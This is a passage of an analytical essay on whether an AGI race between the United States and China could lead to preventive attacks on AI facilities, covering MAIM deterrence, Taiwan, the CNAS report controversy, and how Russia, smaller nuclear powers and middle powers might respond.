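A nuclear war with the United States would be as disastrous for China as the domination it feared. Katzke and Futerman therefore expect a rival to consider a limited attack with cyberweapons, conventional weapons or possibly tactical nuclear weapons, hoping that fear of a wider war would restrain the American response. They argue that having non-nuclear options may make an attack more likely, because the attacker would expect milder retaliation.

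Rendall and his co-authors find it hard to imagine either country going to war to stop a nuclear-armed rival from doing something that looks harmless. Delaney notes that strikes on civilian AI projects are far outside current norms, while cyberattacks are already routine. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that norms adapt, and that mutual assured destruction would have sounded absurd in 1930. But by the time governments accepted that doctrine, the world had seen what nuclear weapons did to Hiroshima and Nagasaki, and there has been no comparable demonstration of AI.

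The two sides also disagree about who would be the aggressor. Rehman and colleagues describe the threat of sabotage as "unilateral and coercive". Hendrycks and Khoja argue that the real aggression is the leader's bid for total dominance, which other states could consider an act of war. A Chinese government that shared that view would find an attack easier to justify at home. But an American president would be unlikely to accept it after an attack on the United States, so the argument does little to reduce the risk of retaliation.

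Delaney gives a 60% chance that China, if it expected to become nearly powerless, would act against American AI and delay it by at least six months. His list of possible actions runs from cyberattacks through covert sabotage, assassinations and missile strikes to nuclear explosions, and he thinks the actions at the end of the list are much less likely than those at the start. He then gives a 60% chance that the United States would back down rather than risk a world war. Multiplying 70%, 60% and 60% gives about 25%, his estimate of the chance that MAIM describes what will happen.

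That figure is too low as an estimate of whether China would attack, because it also requires the United States to give in. Multiplying only the first two numbers gives 42%. The result would be 30% if both were ten percentage points lower and 56% if both were ten points higher. These figures leave out attacks that fail or cause only a short delay, but they include successful cyberattacks as well as missile strikes. Delaney gives no separate figure for open strikes. To illustrate, if one in ten of the attacks he has in mind included open strikes, the chance of such an attack would be about 4%.

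Delaney's three estimates are one analyst's judgements about a future in which the United States comes close to building superintelligence alone. He treats them as largely independent when he multiplies them, but he also says that China would be less likely to attack if it expected the United States to escalate. The estimates are most useful for showing how seriously someone can take the argument without expecting war. Delaney co-wrote an earlier critique of MAIM, yet he still thinks damaging sabotage is nearly as likely as not.

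### Following instead of attacking

China could also respond peacefully to an American lead. Karl Mueller, in his chapter for Kreps and colleagues, suggests that it might become a "fast follower", letting the Americans reach AGI first, copying their work, and relying on its own ability to put the technology to better use. A government with this plan would prioritize espionage and avoid sabotage, which would damage the research it hoped to copy. Chinese leaders might also doubt that Washington could control an AGI built by a private company.

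Following the leader works only if China can copy quickly and use what it copies. Spies might steal a model's weights, the numbers set during training, but China has fewer advanced chips to run the model on. Delaney thinks this shortage might keep China from competing even with the same models. A stolen model would also go out of date quickly if American systems were already designing their successors. Following is therefore a good strategy if AI progresses gradually, but a poor one in an intelligence explosion.

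American security measures could affect which option China chooses. Katzke and Futerman describe a dilemma for the United States. If foreign spies can get into its project, rivals can keep up and the United States gains little by racing. If spies cannot get in, rivals lose a peaceful way of keeping up and have more reason to use force. The American restrictions on distillation and overseas computing power, described earlier, create a milder version of this dilemma, because they may preserve the American lead but also make it harder for China to follow.

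Delaney points out that people who want MAIM to work might advise companies not to adopt the highest level of cybersecurity. Rivals could then watch American projects and, if necessary, sabotage them without missiles. But Hendrycks and colleagues also want companies to keep model weights away from terrorists, and companies would find it difficult to stop criminals while leaving a way in for Chinese intelligence.

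For now, following the United States looks like a better choice for China than attacking it. Following has much smaller downsides, carries little risk of war, and leaves China free to use force later. China would have reason to stop following if its access to American technology were about to end, or if the United States began to pull ahead faster than China could copy its advances.

### Taiwan as another route to war

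China could slow American AI without attacking the United States. A large share of the world's advanced chips comes from Taiwan, which China claims as its own territory. Hendrycks and Khoja say that powerful states could block the supply of the best AI hardware for months or years, and one way to do this would be to blockade Taiwan. American companies would keep the chips they already had but would struggle to get more. China would suffer too, though less in AI than in other industries, because American export controls already deny it many of the best chips. The United States might well respond with force, which could lead to war between the two countries.

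Competition over AI could also make the United States and China less willing to compromise over Taiwan. The United States has more reason to defend Taiwan while American AI depends on the island's factories. China has more reason to act soon if it expects AI to strengthen the forces that would oppose an invasion. James Fearon, writing in the volume by Kreps and colleagues, thinks that AGI-enhanced targeting could help China disable American forces at the start of an attack, if China got AGI first. Once more than one state has AGI, he guesses that it will favour the defender, because an attacker has to expose its forces to take territory. A Chinese leader who agreed, and who expected the United States to reach AGI first, might conclude that China's best chance of taking Taiwan was about to pass.

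A war over Taiwan could lead to attacks on AI facilities even if AI played no part in causing it. Mueller notes that the United States or China might attack the other's AI sector to pressure its government or to weaken its economy and armed forces. Delaney adds that attacks on AI facilities on American soil would seem less outlandish once fighting had begun. China would already have taken the hardest step, which is starting a war with a nuclear-armed state. This route to an attack also fits Levy's view, described earlier, that a preventive motive rarely if ever causes a war by itself.

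Hendrycks and colleagues recommend making more AI chips in the United States. That would reduce what China could gain from a blockade of Taiwan, but it would also give Americans less economic reason to defend the island, so an invasion might look safer to Beijing. The policy could make the United States more secure in the long run, but the new factories would take years to build, and China would know that its ability to cut off the supply was shrinking. That could give China a reason to act before the factories were finished.

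### Could the leader promise restraint?

If China would attack out of fear of domination, the United States could try to remove that fear. Katzke and Futerman propose that both countries agree not to race to superintelligence. They describe the choice as a trust dilemma, in which each state wants to cooperate as long as it expects the other to do so. In their example, each state gets a payoff of 10 if both hold back and 1 if both race. If only one races, it gets 2 and the other gets nothing. With these numbers, a state should hold back if it sees more than a one in nine chance that its rival will too.

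The result depends on Katzke and Futerman's assumption that winning the race is worth little, because the winner might face war, lose control of its AI or lose its democracy. A government that valued winning alone at 12 would race whatever its rival did. Each state would also need to check that the other was keeping the agreement. Katzke and Futerman think this is possible because a superintelligence project would look very different from civilian AI. Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe, in the volume by Kreps and colleagues, are much more pessimistic, arguing that military and civilian AI are often functionally identical, so inspectors would have to look into each country's military and economic secrets.

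Patell and Guest consider a harder case, in which the United States does acquire powerful AI and wants to convince other countries that it will not use the technology to threaten their survival. They call such a threat "trampling". They add a type shift problem to the power shift problem described earlier, because American intentions could also change. Officials leave office, and those who stay may become more ambitious once domination is within reach. The Chinese government could therefore believe that an American promise was sincere and still doubt that it would last.

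In Patell and Guest's simple model, an aggressive government that has promised not to dominate its rival would gain V by doing so and lose m for breaking its promise. It keeps the promise only if m is at least as large as V. Damage to its reputation is unlikely to be a large enough penalty. American voters might not punish a president for breaking a promise to an adversary, and foreign governments might have little power over a state that no longer needed them. Spending money in advance to show good intentions would not help either, because an aggressive government would be willing to pay too. It has even more to gain than a restrained one from avoiding an early attack.

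A country might face a larger penalty for breaking its word if it placed something valuable in another country's hands. The United States, for example, could keep many of its AI chips abroad and use them remotely, on the understanding that the host would seize or destroy them if the United States broke its word. But the chips might be worth much less than world domination, and American forces might be able to take them back.

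The United States could also try to build AI systems that refuse to help dominate anyone. China would then have to check that the known systems do refuse, that no secret ones exist, and that future models will keep the restriction. Even ordinary scientific research by these systems might lead to new weapons. No reliable guarantee of this kind exists today, and Patell and Guest present their most ambitious proposals as speculative.

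They also suggest more modest steps, such as writing respect for other countries' sovereignty into the documents that define how AI models should behave, or requiring the president to consult Congress before a first strike. Each would be weak alone, and some could alarm the people they were meant to reassure. New rules for weapons designed by AI, for example, might imply that such weapons were coming. The restraints would also have to bind companies as well as the government, because Chinese military researchers have treated the work of Google DeepMind, a private laboratory, as part of American state power.

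Modest steps could still reassure China if its leaders were unsure that the United States would gain a decisive strategic advantage. In Patell and Guest's model, if Chinese leaders thought being trampled would be four times as bad as a preventive war, they would attack only if they saw more than a 25% chance of being trampled. If they were sure that the United States would gain a decisive advantage, it would have to persuade them that the chance of its using that advantage against them was below 25%. If they saw an 80% chance that such an advantage was possible, and an 80% chance that the United States would get it if it was, the United States would only have to persuade them that this chance was below about 39%. An evident intelligence explosion would remove much of their doubt, so American promises would have to be most convincing when China had the strongest reason to attack.

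If China expected to catch up within a few years, the promise would only have to last until then. Patell and Guest suggest that American assets held abroad could stay there for a fixed period after American AI reached an agreed level, giving other countries time to negotiate or to advance their own programmes. The United States would have to accept that its lead might be gone by the time it got them back.

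## Whether the leader would attack to keep its lead

Even a leader that had promised restraint might be tempted to attack, either to keep a monopoly on AGI or because it feared that its rival was about to overtake it. Burdette and Demelash think that a preventive war is unlikely, but that a state would be more likely to start one to preserve its own monopoly than to stop a rival from gaining one.

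### What makes a preventive attack more likely

Burdette and Demelash expect a preventive attack mainly when a state foresees a large shift in power that would expose it to a hostile rival, and believes the benefits of using force to stop its decline outweigh the drawbacks. Jack Clark, a co-founder of the AI company Anthropic, quotes their framework in *Import AI 430* (2025). The framework has four variables: the nature of the expected shift in power, how well each form of attack would work, the drawbacks of each, and whether conflict with the rival seems inevitable.

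Burdette and Demelash's concept of inevitable conflict includes excessive demands from a rival that has grown stronger, as well as war. A government might therefore attack a rival even if it never expected that rival to invade. Expectations of conflict also explain why a shift in power between friendly states causes less alarm. If Britain built AGI before the United States, American leaders would be unhappy, but few would consider bombing Britain.

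According to Burdette and Demelash, leaders are more likely to attack if they expect AGI to transform the economy and give its owner a decisive military edge, and more likely still if they think that the change will be fast and that the first country to adopt AGI will stay ahead. An exaggerated forecast could therefore be as dangerous as an accurate one. Clark sees a dilemma for government advisers, because officials need to know how powerful AI might become, but telling them could give them a reason to attack. IAPS reports that influential people in China are more sceptical of superintelligence than their American counterparts. If so, the motive to attack is probably stronger in Washington for now.

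RAND's *Riesgos geopolíticos en una carrera hacia la inteligencia artificial general*, a notice published in Argentina, suggests that uncertainty about AGI might make the pressure to act especially strong, or might discourage leaders from taking great risks while they cannot tell how large or how near the danger is.

Burdette and Demelash's reasons for considering war unlikely are clearer than their reasons for ranking the two motives as they do. They write that leaders might risk war if they believed that AGI would leave them permanently at the mercy of enemies committed to their destruction, that force could prevent this, and that the attack would not lead to a general war that destroyed them anyway. The third belief is very hard to hold about a rival with nuclear weapons. The first is also hard to hold, since a government can dislike and distrust its rival without thinking that the rival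 wants to destroy it.

Burdette and Demelash examined three scenarios for preventive military action. In the first version of their paper, the conclusion compared the likelihood of preventive *wars*. In the later version, *Evaluating the Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced AI*, it compares the likelihood of preventive *attacks*, though the paper still describes the probability of war as low. If the ranking of scenarios also applies to limited strikes, it conflicts more directly with MAIM, whose supporters expect the trailing state to strike first. The two views would then be compatible only on covert sabotage.

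### Why a monopoly might be worth a war

The four variables suggest several reasons why a state with a monopoly on AGI might be more dangerous than a trailing rival. The trailing rival has to act on companies' forecasts, which may be wrong, whereas a state that already has AGI knows what its system can do. The leading state would also recognise the signs that a rival was getting close, because its own developers had recently passed through the same stages.

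The leader would probably also have better means of attack. AGI could help it choose targets, break into the rival's networks and defend its own, and the rival would have no comparable system to respond with. States that attacked nuclear programs in peacetime were always stronger than their targets, and a state with an AGI monopoly would fit that pattern better than China does today. In the bargaining model, the monopoly also makes an attack more likely, but only slightly when the two sides can share what they save by not fighting.

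A state with a monopoly on AGI, however, has less to fear from waiting than a trailing rival does. If the United States had AGI and China then built it too, the United States would lose its monopoly but keep its AGI, economy, allies and nuclear weapons. A trailing China could expect to become nearly powerless. Burdette and Demelash say that the danger is greatest when a shift in power would leave a state open to predation, and losing a monopoly would not by itself leave the United States in that position. To fear predation, American leaders would have to believe that China was going to overtake them, or that two states with AGI could not safely coexist.

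A monopoly is also hard to keep by force. A rival that is six months behind can catch up with one attack that delays the leader by six months, but the leader may have to attack repeatedly because its rival will rebuild. Suppose each attack sets the rival back by a year and carries a 10% risk of general war. Keeping the monopoly for five years would then take five attacks, with a total risk of about 41%. These numbers are invented, but a risk that seems acceptable once can become very dangerous when repeated. The leader would also have to stop every other country that came close to AGI, whereas a state trying to prevent a monopoly has only one programme to stop.

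The leader might need to delay its rivals only briefly if it could use the time to gain a decisive strategic advantage, because it could then prevent rival programmes with threats alone. A leader may therefore be most dangerous when it thinks it needs just a few more months to gain that advantage.

The stronger motive also may not lead to the more likely attack, because a state can try to prevent a monopoly during any close race but can fight to preserve one only if a monopoly exists. Suppose there is a 25% chance that the United States will get AGI well before China, and a 4% chance that China will openly attack to prevent it. For the two kinds of attack to be equally likely overall, there would have to be a 16% chance that the United States would attack to keep its monopoly once it had one. If developers on both sides reach AGI within weeks of each other, there may never be a monopoly to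 defend.

### Staying ahead without force

A leader usually has safer ways than war to protect its position. In written testimony to the House select committee on China, Kyle Chan compared AI spending by American and Chinese companies. Alibaba, one of China's largest AI companies, plans to invest over $53 billion in AI over three years. Microsoft spent about $80 billion in 2025 alone, and Microsoft, Alphabet, Amazon and Meta together plan to spend $650 billion in 2026. Chan concluded that the United States would have a decisive advantage if the race depended only on computing power. The United States can also restrict chip exports to China, which is much less likely to start a war than bombing the data centres where China uses the chips.

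The leader has the least reason to attack if AGI is as powerful as its most enthusiastic supporters expect. If AI begins to improve itself, so that the state with the best AI improves fastest, the leader will pull further ahead without attacking, and by Copeland's reasoning it should wait. At the other extreme, if AGI brings only modest advantages, a monopoly on it is not worth a war.

A preventive attack by a monopolist makes most sense between these extremes, where AGI brings great power but a rival can copy it quickly. Nuclear weapons met both conditions in the 1940s. They transformed the balance of power, and the Soviet Union tested its own only four years after the United States did. The United States did not attack to keep its monopoly. AGI might be even easier to copy if spies could steal a finished model. A government that discovered such a theft would know it was about to lose its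 lead and might have only weeks to respond.

Nuclear deterrence creates a similar difficulty. If Chinese nuclear weapons would survive an American attack, the United States would be risking its own cities to keep China from becoming its equal in AI. If AGI had made those weapons useless, American leaders could probably get what they wanted by threatening force. They would have a strong reason to attack only if their ability to disarm China was temporary, for example if they feared that a Chinese AGI would soon find ways to hide and protect the country's missiles. Even then, a president would have to act on advice that nobody could check.

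War with China would also threaten the American AI industry. If the war stopped chip production in Taiwan, the United States could lose much of the lead it was fighting to keep. New chip factories in the United States would reduce this danger, but they would also weaken one of the practical reasons for American restraint.

Like Frelinger and Mueller, Burdette and Demelash recommend making AI facilities harder to destroy, with "dispersed, hardened, and redundant data centers". If the United States follows this advice, a Chinese attack becomes less likely to succeed, but an American one does not, because only China can protect Chinese data centres. An American government worried that it might be tempted to attack would have to accept, or even welcome, measures that made China's programme harder to destroy. It is hard to imagine a president defending that policy in public.

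### If the United States expected to be overtaken

The United States might also attack because it was about to lose its lead. Jacob Stokes, who served on the Obama administration's national security staff, considers this possibility in *Superpowers and AGI*, the August 2026 CNAS report. The report assumes that AGI is imminent or already exists and examines how it would affect competition between the United States and China. According to the Shanghai news site Guancha's *“鲁莽至极”，美智库竟提议袭击中国数据中心* (2026), the report accepts that American models are months ahead but warns that China could make a sudden breakthrough in a field such as robotics.

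In the bargaining model, a United States in this position would be a declining state, even if its models were still the best in the world. It would be attacking to prevent a monopoly, which Burdette and Demelash consider the less likely motive. So the case Stokes describes is closer to MAIM's prediction about trailing states, with the United States as the trailing state, than to the argument about preserving a monopoly.

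News coverage of the report caused a dispute over whether Stokes had recommended bombing China. Collins (2026) attributed that advice to him in the headline of *Bomb Chinese data centers to prevent development of AGI*. *US Think Tank Proposes Military Strikes on Chinese AI Data Centers* (2026), an AI-generated entry in the OECD's database of AI incidents, also called the strikes a "recommendation". Some readers replied that the report did not discuss strikes at all.

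Neither account is right. The executive summary and the nine recommendations do not mention strikes. The closest they come is the scenario exercise described earlier, on when and how the United States might intervene against a Chinese AGI effort. But Wilkins (2026), in *Former Obama Admin Official Says It's Time To Consider Military Strikes*, quotes the report's suggestion that a "laggard state" might sabotage the leader's systems through physical infiltration or cyberattack. Wilkins also quotes its view that cyberattacks "might not provoke large-scale retaliation" and the remark that "data centers can be bombed with conventional munitions". The French article *Un ancien responsable de l'administration Obama estime qu'il est temps d'envisager* quotes the report's warning that bombing would be the most dangerous option and the one most likely to lead to war.

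Stokes lists bombing as something a government might consider, but does not advise it. At an online event in early September, however, he said that the Defense Department, the National Security Agency and other bodies should begin to work out what intelligence they would need to justify such action. This exercise could persuade officials that no strike would work, but it could also produce a list of targets and make the people involved used to the idea.

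Wang (2026), in *他抛出导火索！美军轰炸中共国？*, reports that Stokes later explained on social media that he was describing what either country could do if it fell behind. The phrase "laggard state" supports this. However, the recommendations are for American policymakers and concern only a Chinese programme. A reader in Beijing could accept the explanation and still conclude that an influential American think tank wanted the US government to prepare to attack that programme.

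Bombing might be least effective in the situation Stokes describes. China has much less computing power than the United States, so it would probably need a better method to overtake it. American bombs could destroy the computers that ran the method, but Chinese researchers would still know how it worked. But because China has fewer advanced chips, it would find each large data centre harder to replace, and it would need many chips to use an AGI across its economy and armed forces. A strike that came too late to prevent the discovery could therefore still limit how widely China used it.

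Theft, which CNAS also wants the United States to prepare for, looks more attractive. It would suit the United States better than China, because American companies could run a stolen Chinese model on far more hardware than its inventors had. The United States might then regain its lead without destroying anything. But according to Guancha, Stokes acknowledged that for decades the American government has not been organised to obtain technological secrets by espionage. If its spies failed, it would have to consider more violent options or accept second place.

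Frelinger and Mueller propose an "AGI Rideout" strategy to help the United States avoid disaster whichever country reaches AGI first. The United States would make its AI industry more resilient and develop ways to counter an enemy's new AI-enabled weapons. The strategy is not meant to win the race or slow it down. A government that had followed it would have less reason to panic if China made a breakthrough. But these preparations take years, and a leader that expects to stay ahead may see little need for them until it is too late.

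### How critics answered Stokes

William Hartung, who studies arms issues at the Project On Government Oversight, a Washington non-profit, objected that a strike on Chinese data centres could start a war between two nuclear powers. Guancha also quotes him as calling it extremely reckless to attack the centres because of what they might do in the future. Every preventive attack relies on a forecast, but this objection is especially strong for AI, because a data centre reveals much less about how close a state is to AGI than highly enriched uranium does about how close it is to a bomb.

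The most detailed threat of retaliation came from Hu Xijin, a former editor of the Chinese state-run newspaper Global Times. In *胡锡进：若美军事打击中国数据中心，应反击其本土目标*, Hu (2026) proposed that China treat an attack on its data centres as a declaration of war. He said it should first hit American bases and data centres in the Asia-Pacific region, and then targets in the United States itself, using intercontinental missiles with conventional warheads. Each missile, he said, would cost only a few hundred million yuan.

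If China carried out Hu's plan, American officers would see intercontinental missiles approaching and would have no reliable way to tell that the warheads were conventional. They might have only minutes to decide whether to launch their own missiles. A conventional strike on a data centre could therefore lead to nuclear war even if both governments meant to avoid it.

Hu was writing as a retired journalist and noted that officials in both countries avoid discussing such scenarios in public, so his article is poor evidence of Chinese military plans. He was also openly trying to deter the United States, which gave him a reason to exaggerate. But his account of when Washington would attack is close to Burdette and Demelash's framework. He thinks an attack cannot be ruled out if other kinds of pressure have failed to hold China back, American leaders think they can destroy the targets, and they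 expect China not to strike back. China can influence the last condition most easily, and making a public threat takes little effort.

Hu also called for China to have more than 1,000 usable nuclear warheads as soon as possible. He had made this demand many times before, but the CNAS report gave him a new argument for it. Guancha accepted that a think-tank report is not government policy, but complained that discussing strikes so openly "poisons the atmosphere". If such discussion helps convince China that it needs a larger arsenal, an American attack will become more dangerous and therefore less likely. The discussion could also make Chinese leaders more likely to believe, during a crisis, that an attack was coming.

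### Whether it matters who gets there first

All these reasons for attacking assume that it matters a great deal which state builds AGI first. *Six Ways AI Could Cause the Next Big War* (Burdette, Mueller, Mitre and Hoak, 2025) disputes this, arguing that adopting AI quickly matters more than inventing it first. An army that receives a powerful system still has to buy equipment, retrain its people and change how it fights, so a rival that gets the same system a year later but uses it better could end up stronger. This argument helps explain the view that war is unlikely, but it isn't independent support for that view because Burdette worked on both studies.

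Perry World House's essay *International Security and Artificial General Intelligence* reaches a similar conclusion from the nature of war. It accepts that AGI would probably bring military advantages but considers them uncertain and easy to overstate. It argues that armed forces have to keep adapting to their opponents, which limits even a perfect intelligence's ability to win easily. On this view, the first state to build AGI would gain less than its rivals feared, and they would have time to respond.

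If adoption matters most, an attack on the leading laboratories is also less useful. The attacker would have to disrupt the use of AI in thousands of factories, offices and military units, most of which it could not reach without a full-scale war. The shift in power would also be gradual, and in the bargaining model a gradual decline gives a state much less reason to fight than a sudden one.

The argument is less reassuring if adoption becomes fast. Clark notes that slow diffusion would reduce the risk of preventive attack because states would feel they had time to catch up, but that self-improving AI might spread through the economy and the armed forces very quickly. An AGI could write the software and plan the training needed for its own adoption. Building new factories and weapons would take longer, but an AGI might save some time there too.

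The United States might also worry that China will put AI to use faster, even if American models are better. Stokes thinks China could overtake the United States partly because of its strength in robotics. American leaders who measured power by adoption might therefore feel less secure than their lead in models suggests. But they would gain little from bombing data centres, because the advantage they feared would lie in China's factories and its workers' skills.

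## Whether states outside the race would escalate

About 190 countries have no realistic chance of building the most capable AI, but the winner of the race could have great power over all of them. *Modeling the geopolitics of AI development*, which expects trailing states to attack, argues that middle powers' safety depends on events they cannot control. To be safe, they need a superpower to win without setting off a devastating war, keep control of its AI, and then respect weaker countries' sovereignty even though it could safely ignore their wishes.

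### Why outsiders might be more dangerous

China could respond to an American lead by copying American work and catching up later. A state outside the race could not, so it has less to gain by waiting. *Superintelligence vs. The Second Strike* argues that nuclear weapons mainly give a state time to improve its own AI and protect its forces. China could use that time because it has an AI industry, but a nuclear-armed state without one would only fall further behind.

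Such a state would also have to act early. Pimpale points out that sabotaging training runs or disrupting the supply chain stops working once the rival's lead is large enough, because the rival will already have trained very capable systems.

Outsiders may also feel they have less to lose. Under MAIM, the United States and China restrain each other partly because each has AI projects that the other could damage. If Russian hackers ruined an American training run, the United States would have no comparable Russian project to attack in return. It would have to find another punishment or let the attack pass. But outsiders still have cities, power grids and armed forces that the leader could target.

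### Why most would hold back

Few outsiders could stop a superpower's AI programme. Modern War Institute's *Data Center Warfare* predicts that most American and Chinese data centres will stay inside national borders, which protects them from all but the most aggressive attacks. A country like Canada or Japan has no realistic way to destroy dozens of sites in the United States or China, and would face overwhelming retaliation if it tried.

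Outsiders with nuclear weapons could threaten to use them, but *Modeling the geopolitics of AI development* considers this very shaky deterrence because the red lines would be "both hazy and terminal". Nobody could say exactly which advance in AI crossed a red line, and the punishment for crossing one would be nuclear war, with no smaller penalties first. A superpower could reasonably doubt that any government would invite its own destruction over an ambiguous training run.

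An outsider that feared domination by either superpower would also have to stop both the American and Chinese AI programmes. China would only have to stop the American one, but if Britain somehow disabled American AI, China would probably take the lead. Attacking only one programme makes sense for a state that could accept the other superpower's victory.

Many states outside the race depend on the AI they would be attacking. Their companies, public services and armed forces use American or Chinese models, and an attack could suddenly end that access.

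Even a state that could delay the leader would rather let another state do it. Suppose each of five threatened states would gain 10 from a strike that delayed the leader's programme, whoever carried it out, and the attacker would lose 6 to retaliation. A state that strikes nets 4, which is better than the 0 it gets if nobody strikes but worse than the 10 it gets if another state does.

Game theorists call this a volunteer's dilemma. If the five states cannot agree on who should act, each may gamble that another will. In the symmetric equilibrium, each strikes with just enough probability to leave the others indifferent between striking and waiting. Striking is worth 4 for certain, so waiting must offer a 40% chance of getting 10. The chance that all four other states wait is therefore 60%, so each state has about an 88% chance of waiting and a 12% chance of striking.

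| Number of threatened states | Chance that any one of them strikes | Chance that at least one strikes |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100% | 100% |
| 2 | 40% | 64% |
| 5 | 12% | 47% |
| 10 | 6% | 43% |

In this example, a strike becomes less likely as more states feel threatened. The numbers are invented, and they favor the attacker because any state's strike would succeed. If an outsider had only a 50% chance of success, it could expect to gain 5 and lose 6, so it would never strike.

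In practice, China has more to lose than most outsiders and far better means of attack, so the other threatened states have good reason to leave the attack to China. The threatened states could also attack together and share the losses. If five states divided the retaliation equally, each would lose only 1.2. But any of them could promise to join and then back out, and the leader might discover the plot while they were still negotiating. Libya's failure to find partners for a strike on Dimona suggests that such a coalition is hard to form.

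### Russia

Russia has a very large nuclear arsenal and almost no ability to compete in AI. *Superintelligence vs. The Second Strike* describes a scenario in which the United States and China cover their territory with factories that build more factories. Russia's oil and trade would soon matter little, and nuclear weapons would be its only real source of influence. The essay compares this to the fall of the Soviet Union, which the United States outgrew and outlasted without defeating it in war.

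A decline of this kind might never give Russia an obvious moment to attack. The United States could demand one concession at a time, each too small to justify a nuclear war, while using deniable attacks to weaken Russian industry. According to the essay, nobody can predict when such a demand would go too far, because that depends on a government's fears for its survival, on domestic politics and even on personal honour. Russia might therefore be more likely to lash out after years of pressure than to plan a strike on American laboratories in advance.

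There is some evidence that Russia's government takes the stakes seriously. The World Economic Forum (2018) quotes President Vladimir Putin's statement that whoever wins the race for AI superiority "will become the ruler of the world". But Putin said this years before today's AI systems existed, and we can't infer from it what he would risk to stop somebody else from winning.

Russian military thinking is better evidence of how Russia might act. *Waltzing into uncertainty* (Zatsepina, 2026) describes Russian "strategic deterrence" as a continuous effort to influence adversaries in peace and war through military and non-military measures. Russia also has a tradition of ambiguous threats and early escalation. A government with this outlook could treat cyberattacks, sabotage and nuclear warnings as parts of one campaign, and might begin well before a Western government expected it to. The paper's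 analysis is conceptual and makes no claims about how Russia uses AI in its nuclear decisions.

Russia could act against American AI without reaching targets in the United States. The Modern War Institute warns that Russia may find new ways to threaten or exploit data centres in Europe. Russia could also sabotage the supply chain. *Modeling the geopolitics of AI development* names the Netherlands, Taiwan and South Korea as critical suppliers, and Russian agents could easily reach the Netherlands. Damage to Dutch factories, like a blockade of Taiwan, would slow American AI only gradually. Attacking a NATO member would also be dangerous for Russia, but its nuclear weapons would discourage a large military response to sabotage that did not kill large numbers of people.

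Russia might also be able to accept a Chinese victory. *Superintelligence vs. The Second Strike* suggests that Russia could avoid becoming obsolete if another country, such as China, gave it computing power and advanced models. Moscow could then gain from attacking only the American programme, unlike a European government that feared both superpowers. But if Russia relied on China for AI, it might also leave the attack to China.

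### North Korea, Pakistan and Israel

*Superintelligence vs. The Second Strike* considers the small nuclear powers much easier to dominate than Russia or China. They have fewer warheads and fewer ways to deliver them, and most depend heavily on other countries. China, for example, can pressure North Korea through its coal and food imports. But even a small arsenal can be hard to neutralise. The essay estimates that the United States would need more than 1,600 interceptors in space to be confident of destroying a single North Korean Hwasong-18 missile, because the interceptors would have to cover the whole planet.

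North Korea has made the most explicit threats. According to the Arms Control Association's *North Korea Passes Nuclear Law*, the "automatic" strike in North Korea's 2022 law would follow a plan decided in advance. The provision responded to the possibility of an attack to kill the country's leaders, which South Korea and the United States have simulated in joint exercises. 38 North's *Quick Take* (2026) reports that a revised constitution lets Kim Jong Un delegate a nuclear counterstrike to the Nuclear Forces Command, but considers this very probably a public statement of existing practice. The revision is therefore weak evidence that North Korea has become more willing to escalate.

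Both texts concern retaliation for an attack on North Korea, which is very different from striking another country's AI programme first. Advanced AI might make Kim more afraid of assassination, but bombing an American data centre would bring about the war he wants to deter. North Korean hackers are a more realistic danger, though they might rather steal a model than destroy it, since a poor and isolated country could use it.

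There is little evidence on Pakistan, so any judgement has to rest mainly on its general position. Its nuclear forces exist chiefly to deter India. Pakistan would probably worry more about an India equipped with American AI than about the American programme itself, and it could respond by hiding its weapons better or building more of them. It has no obvious way to stop AI development in the United States.

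Evidence on how Israel would respond to an AI race is also thin. Israel has struck weaker states in its own region to stop their nuclear programmes. But it relies on the United States for weapons and diplomatic support, so it has good reason to seek access to American AI and little reason to attack it. If AI ever led Israel to use force, a regional enemy's facilities would be a more plausible target than a superpower's.

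### Britain and France

Britain and France could do terrible damage to either superpower, but the United States, the current leader, is their ally. CSIS's *Northwood Declaration* describes the British deterrent as traditionally close to the United States, and British submarines carry American-built missiles. A British threat against American data centres is hard to imagine unless the alliance had already collapsed. If China were about to win, both countries would have more reason to fear the result, but they would expect the United States to respond.

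France is more independent and is already strengthening its forces. Engelsberg Ideas' *The problem with a French-led European deterrent* reports that President Emmanuel Macron announced a policy of "forward deterrence" in March 2026. France will have more warheads and keep the total secret, and it may send nuclear-capable jets to allied countries. The policy concerns the defence of Europe, so it is not evidence that France is preparing for a conflict over AI. It could still make French weapons harder to destroy in a surprise attack.

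Pimpale notes that neither country has mobile missile launchers on land, so both would depend very heavily on their submarines staying hidden. AI might expose this weakness, which gives them a reason to add other kinds of nuclear forces. Doing so would be much safer than attacking a superpower's AI programme. But more weapons may help only for a while if, as Pimpale expects, AI makes them cheap to counter.

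### Automatic retaliation

A weak nuclear state can also prepare to retaliate without its leaders, but not every such arrangement is automated. Officers may be authorized to fire if their leaders die, or ordered to follow a fixed plan. A fully automated system would instead leave the decision to a machine. North Korea's law uses the word "automatic", but its published arrangements suggest that people would launch the weapons under orders.

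AI Frontiers' *AI Will Not Start a Nuclear War, but Humans Might* argues that no government is likely to delegate a nuclear launch to machines. Several governments have given assurances about human control, but *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* doubts that all nuclear powers would maintain it.

Automation would also be riskiest for the weak states most tempted by it. Today's AI systems are vulnerable to manipulation, and a weak state's system would have to resist an opponent with much better AI. Even without automation, APLN's *Comparing North Korea’s Nuclear Forces Policy Laws* warns, the 2022 clause makes nuclear use by accident or miscalculation more likely.

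*Superintelligence vs. The Second Strike* mentions more extreme measures for a desperate state, such as setting off a huge bomb on its own territory to spread fallout abroad, or using an engineered biological weapon. Such threats might discourage an invasion, but they would be a poor way to stop AI development, because few people would believe that a government would poison the world, including its own country, over a foreign company's better model.

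### Middle powers without nuclear weapons

The simplest strategy for a middle power is to ally itself with one superpower and hope that its ally wins, which *Modeling the geopolitics of AI development* calls the "Vassal's Wager." The superpower must develop advanced AI first, avoid a major war, keep control of its AI, and still respect its ally's sovereignty afterwards. Even if each condition had an 80% chance of being met given the ones before it, all four would be met only about 41% of the time. The wager may still be better than attacking, because a middle power that fought a superpower would be much less likely to keep its independence.

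The London think tank Chatham House takes a more positive view of alignment. The United Arab Emirates gave up its hopes of full technological independence and used its money, energy and location to gain privileged access to American AI. Chatham House calls it "a valued partner, not a vassal state". That may be true while the United States needs foreign money and electricity, but it is little evidence of what would happen after the United States had superintelligence. Alignment also puts data centres in places that are easier to attack than the American interior, as Iran has shown.

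AI Frontiers' *In the Race for AI Supremacy, Can Countries Stay Neutral?* says that other middle powers, including Japan, India, Canada and much of Europe, are leaving their options open. That gives them some room to bargain.

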